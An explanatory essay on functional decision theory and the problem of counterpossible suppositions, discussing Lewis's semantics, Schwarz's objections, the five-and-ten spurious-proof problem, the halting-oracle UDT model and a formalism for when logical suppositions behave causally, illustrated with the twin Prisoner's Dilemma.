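An agent in the twin game already knows that she is one of two unconnected copies, so none of these physical links gives her a reason to cooperate. She has to ask what would happen if the function that both players compute returned "cooperate". But the function is deterministic and its input is fixed, so it has exactly one output. Suppose that output is "defect". Then it is mathematically impossible for the function to return "cooperate", just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 7337. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*.

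An agent who cooperates has the same problem, because she has to suppose that her function returned "defect" to compare the two options. So whatever an FDT agent chooses, she rejects the alternative on the basis of a counterpossible.

### Why ordinary suppositions don't work

David Lewis's standard account, from 1973, counts an "if it were" statement as true when its second part is true in the possible worlds most like our own where its first part is true. The first part of a counterpossible is true in no possible world, so no world can make the statement false, and every counterpossible counts as true. On this account, it is true that the agent would have won $1,000,000 if her function had returned "cooperate", and also true that she would have won nothing if it had.

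Schwarz raises the same difficulty using mathematical proofs. To show there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept everything that follows from the supposition, however absurd. If FDT agents supposed things this way, they could conclude that two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would leave the second box empty, full, or containing a round square.

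Schwarz has two further worries. First, an agent who supposes that her function returned something else presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything if she doubted that 0 and 1 are different. But basic arithmetic can entail what the function really returns. She would then be certain of the axioms and certain that one of their consequences is false, which breaks the laws of probability. Second, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximisation from more basic principles, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's suppositions obey those laws.

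The other worry is what else would change if FDT's output were different. A causal agent supposes that one event happened differently at one place and time, whereas a claim about what FDT returns isn't about any place or time. Say that FDT in fact returns B on one problem and B′ on another. If an FDT agent supposes that it returned A on the first, it's unclear whether she can still assume that it returns B′ on the second. If she can't, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

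Some logicians have developed theories on which counterpossibles can be false. The literature includes Daniel Nolan's 1997 paper on impossible worlds and, more recently, *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). A logic like this could stop everything from following from an impossibility, but the agent in the twin game would still need to know what does follow, such as whether her twin would cooperate.

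### What FDT's authors concede

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They would like to have an operator, true(φ), that adjusts an agent's beliefs to fit the supposition that a logical statement φ is true, much as do(X = x) does for a causal variable. An FDT agent with beliefs P and observations x would then choose the a that maximises

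E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

They admit it isn't clear how to define this operator. Their published formula avoids the problem by assuming the agent already has a graph of logical dependencies. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT, and don't know whether it has a satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework.

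Some defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) see the difficulty of supposing a different output as technical rather than philosophical. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, yet mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from each. An FDT agent also doesn't have to evaluate every counterpossible, meaning every conditional with an impossible antecedent. She only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if her function returned something else, and people seem to do this reasonably well.

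The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician can explore both possibilities without supposing anything she knows to be false. An agent who has no idea what she will choose is in a similar position. But Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an FDT agent who is almost certain, before she chooses, that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem. To evaluate taking both, she has to work out the consequences of something she is almost sure is impossible.

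### Proofs and the five-and-ten problem

A proof-based agent tries to avoid such suppositions by considering only what it can prove. Like the agent with a Simulator and a Correlator, it looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u", where A() is its own program and U() is the world's, and chooses the act with the highest u. In the twin game, U() calls A() once for each player. Anyone can see from this code that if A() returns "cooperate", U() returns $1,000,000, even without knowing what A() returns.

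But "if" has a weak meaning in these proofs. In arithmetic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if the agent defects, every statement that begins "if A() returns 'cooperate'" is true, including "if A() returns 'cooperate', then the agent wins nothing."

The five-and-ten problem shows how this can lead an agent to choose badly. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount it takes. It looks for a proof of what each act is worth, then takes the act with the higher proven worth. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

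1. Suppose that P has a proof and the agent finds it. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took the $5 and got $5. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can establish this by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also explains why FairBot cooperates with itself, the system can therefore prove P.
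5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 is worth nothing, but it could prove that only because it takes the $5. The same thing can happen in the twin game if P is the statement that defecting pays $1,000 and cooperating pays nothing. An agent that proves P will defect, and so will its copy, which makes P true.

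According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent that goes along with any proof about what it will do can be led to take any action, whether it finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

Having the agent prefer short proofs doesn't work because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, spurious proofs can be short too, and get hardly any longer when the world is harder to predict. Making the agent uncertain about its situation doesn't help much either. If it is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, a spurious proof can still mislead it about that case.

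Another idea is for the agent to act at random occasionally, so that neither act is ever impossible. In the twin game, this leads to cooperation only if the two machines share their random choices, which the ban on communication seems to exclude. Suppose the program normally defects, but in each room there is an independent 2% chance that a coin toss decides instead. The twin then cooperates 1% of the time, whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000. If a single coin toss replaced the choice in both rooms, the players' acts would always match, and cooperating would be worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

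### Playing chicken with the universe

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a LessWrong post, avoids spurious proofs by making the agent defy any proof about its own choice. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. An agent with an oracle can find out whether a statement has a proof of any length, by asking whether a program that searches for one would stop. Let S be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. The agent follows three steps:

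1. If S proves that the agent won't take some act, take that act immediately. The post calls this "playing chicken with the universe".
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If there is no such proof for some act, give up.
3. Take the act with the highest u.

In the five-and-ten problem, S can prove directly from the code of U() that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. If S could also prove the spurious statement that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0, it could combine the two to prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10 at step 1, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only true statements, it can't prove the spurious statement. The earlier argument fails because it assumed that an agent that found the spurious proof would take the $5.

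The post uses Newcomb's problem to show that the model works and says that the proof carries over to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. In the twin game, S proves that the agent gets $1,000,000 if A() returns "cooperate" and $1,000 if it returns "defect". If S also proved a second value for either act, it could prove that the agent won't take that act, but the agent would then take it at step 1, contradicting the proof. S can therefore prove only the two correct values, so the agent cooperates.

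The agent never has to make sense of an impossible supposition. Once it cooperates, "if A() returns 'defect', then Santa appears" is true in the weak sense of "if". But S can't prove that statement, because S can't prove that the agent won't defect. We can work out that the agent cooperates, but only by assuming that everything S proves is true, which S can't prove about itself. So the model depends on the agent's formal system being unable to prove what the agent will choose.

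No computer could contain a halting oracle. An earlier version searched only for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the world program determined what that length should be. The model also gives no advice when some act has no provable value. A commenter working on the approach called the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial between identical programs and moderately difficult between different ones, and wrote that "we have no foothold at all" if the players also have different payoffs.

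### Which players compute the same function?

An agent can't tell what depends on its function's output without knowing which other systems compute that function. If the other player runs identical code, it is easy to prove that both players compute the same function without working out what the code returns.

If the other player runs **different code**, the agent has to prove that the two programs return the same thing. This is easy if they differ only in their variable names, but no method can determine whether it is true for every pair of programs. In one proposal the agent, like the one with a Correlator, looks for functions that it can prove equal to its own and changes their outputs along with its own. It therefore cooperates with a copy written in different code if it finds such a proof.

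Two programs that return the same answer aren't necessarily linked. Suppose the other program cooperates unconditionally. If the agent could prove that its own output matches this program's, it would think that defecting makes the other program defect too, so it would cooperate and miss an easy $1,000. The halting-oracle model prevents this, because a proof of the match would also prove that the agent won't defect, and the agent defects at step 1 if there is such a proof. S can therefore link two programs only by a proof that doesn't determine what they return.

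The right choice is less clear against a player who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein think cooperating seems prudent. With the payoffs used here, EDT assigns an expected value of $900,000 to cooperating and $101,000 to defecting, if the 90% applies whichever act the agent chooses. FDT's recommendation depends on why the players' choices match.

If the other player runs the agent's function but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, setting the function's output to "cooperate" makes that player 90% likely to cooperate. FDT therefore gives the same values as EDT and recommends cooperating. If the other player instead uses an unrelated method, and the two tend to agree only because they had similar teachers, the case is like the smoking lesion for an FDT agent. Her function's output makes no difference to what the other player does, so she defects.

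| Other player | EDT | FDT | Agent in the halting-oracle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical code | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Different code for the same function | Cooperates if she expects a match | Cooperates if her graph includes the link | Cooperates if S can prove that the outputs match |
| Same function with a 10% error rate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates if U() averages over the errors |
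| Unrelated method that matches 90% of the time | Cooperates | Defects | Gives up if S can't prove what the other player does |

Knowing how often two players agree is enough for EDT but not for FDT. In practice, another player's method might be partly related to the agent's, and FDT has no general rule for how much of the correlation to count.

### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz asks why FDT should have the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." This could be true, because some possible agents choose A, whether or not they follow FDT.

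In the twin game, the agent would suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates. The result depends on what she holds fixed about her twin. If she holds fixed that he is her exact copy, he is that kind of agent too, and cooperating wins $1,000,000. If she holds fixed the program actually running in his room, supposing that she is different doesn't change him, so defecting is better by $1,000. Both situations are possible, so Schwarz's version avoids supposing something impossible, but it doesn't tell the agent what to hold fixed.

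It would also help with his case of the man whose father followed FDT and faced the same choice about having children. Under FDT, the man supposes that the theory gives different advice, which would have changed what his father did. If he only supposes that he himself is the kind of person who has no children, his father need not have been that kind of person.

Schwarz finds FDT's advice to cooperate in the twin game "insane", but accepts that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

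*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also objects that FDT has the agent assume that f(x) = b when f(x) is really a. It proposes imagining a consistent world with a different past instead. To have decided differently, the agent would have had to be different in the past, and a predictor who studied her would then have predicted something else. In the twin game, this means imagining that the copying machine copied a different program, so that both players would have cooperated. This scenario is possible, but a causal theorist will say that the agent can't now choose what the machine copied.

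Yudkowsky and Soares reply to critics of this kind that CDT also relies on impossible suppositions. A causal agent who took both boxes and found only $1,000 will say that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only one. She is imagining that a perfect predictor would have made a mistake. They think she imagines a different physical act while holding the output of her decision function fixed.

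Schwarz denies that CDT works like this. He thinks that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we also imagine her decision function returning "one box". On this reading, a causal agent who considers cooperating in the twin game imagines that her own program is different and her twin's is not. This could have happened, although it contradicts what she knows about the copying. An FDT agent keeps the fact that the players are copies and gives up a fact about what their function returns. So under each theory, the agent sets aside something she could know for certain. CDT's advantage is that its supposition is at least possible, while FDT's is that its supposition preserves the one fact that makes the twin game different from any other Prisoner's Dilemma.

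### Marking the copies by hand

A search over programs avoids counterpossibles in another way. It runs the environment program once with each available policy as the input, like evaluating x + 2 for different values of x. The environment returns $1,000,000 when given a cooperating policy and $1,000 when given a defecting one, and both statements are true, just as 3 + 2 is 5 and 4 + 2 is 6. The search therefore doesn't require supposing that a fixed program returned something it doesn't return.

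But the programmer has to decide which parts of the environment call the policy, just as somebody had to decide whether the world program calls A() twice or calls A() and B(). If the programmer pastes in the twin's code instead of calling `policy` a second time, changing the policy changes only the agent's act, and the search selects defection. Both versions return the same result for the policy the agent actually runs, so we can't learn which one to search by running them with that policy.

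A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* noticed the same problem with a different construction, which replaces the agent in the world program with an equivalent one that the formal system can't predict. The commenter pointed out that if we can already find every instance of the agent to replace, we have solved the problem the construction was meant to solve.

### When logical suppositions behave like causal ones

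A formalism from 2025 leaves open where FDT's suppositions come from and asks when they behave like causal ones. For each policy π, it takes as given a probability distribution over complete histories that fit π. Write P_π(h) for the probability of history h on the supposition that the agent follows π. A problem is *formally causal* if, for any two policies π and π′,

P_π(h) = P_π′(h) for every history h that fits both

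Changing what the agent would do in some situation can't affect the probability of a history in which that situation never arises.

One problem that fails this condition is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent first sees a coin land heads or tails. Her opponent's move is a perfect prediction of what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The history in which the coin lands heads and both players cooperate fits both the policy of always cooperating and the policy of cooperating on heads and defecting on tails. The first policy gives this history a probability of one half, but the second gives it a probability of zero, because the opponent would defect. So the problem isn't formally causal.

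The ordinary twin game satisfies the condition. The agent has only one situation to respond to, and no history fits both cooperating and defecting, so there is no shared history on which the two policies could differ. CDT can still recommend defection, because applying it in this formalism also requires specifying which events depend on the agent's actual policy and which depend on the one she is imagining. On the usual causal reading, her twin's act depends on her actual policy and her own act depends on the imagined one, so she defects. If both acts depend on the imagined policy, CDT gives the same recommendation as FDT.

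The same formalism includes a rule, *disambiguative decision theory*, that doesn't need a separate supposition for each policy. The agent has a set of hypotheses about what will happen. For each policy, she counts only the losses in histories that fit it and finds the hypothesis under which those losses are greatest. She chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

In the twin game, we can define her loss as the amount by which her winnings fall short of $1,001,000. Suppose that her only hypotheses are that both players cooperate and that both defect:

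| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent considers cooperating** | $1,000 | Doesn't fit, so $0 | $1,000 |
| **Agent considers defecting** | Doesn't fit, so $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

She cooperates without asking what would have happened if her function had returned something else. In more complicated problems, the rule may match FDT only after many repetitions. Oddly, adding the same amount to every loss can also change which action the rule selects.

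The agent still has to know which hypotheses to leave out. If she also considers the two cases where the players choose differently, the greatest loss from cooperating rises to $1,001,000, because her twin might defect. The greatest loss from defecting is still $1,000,000, so she defects.
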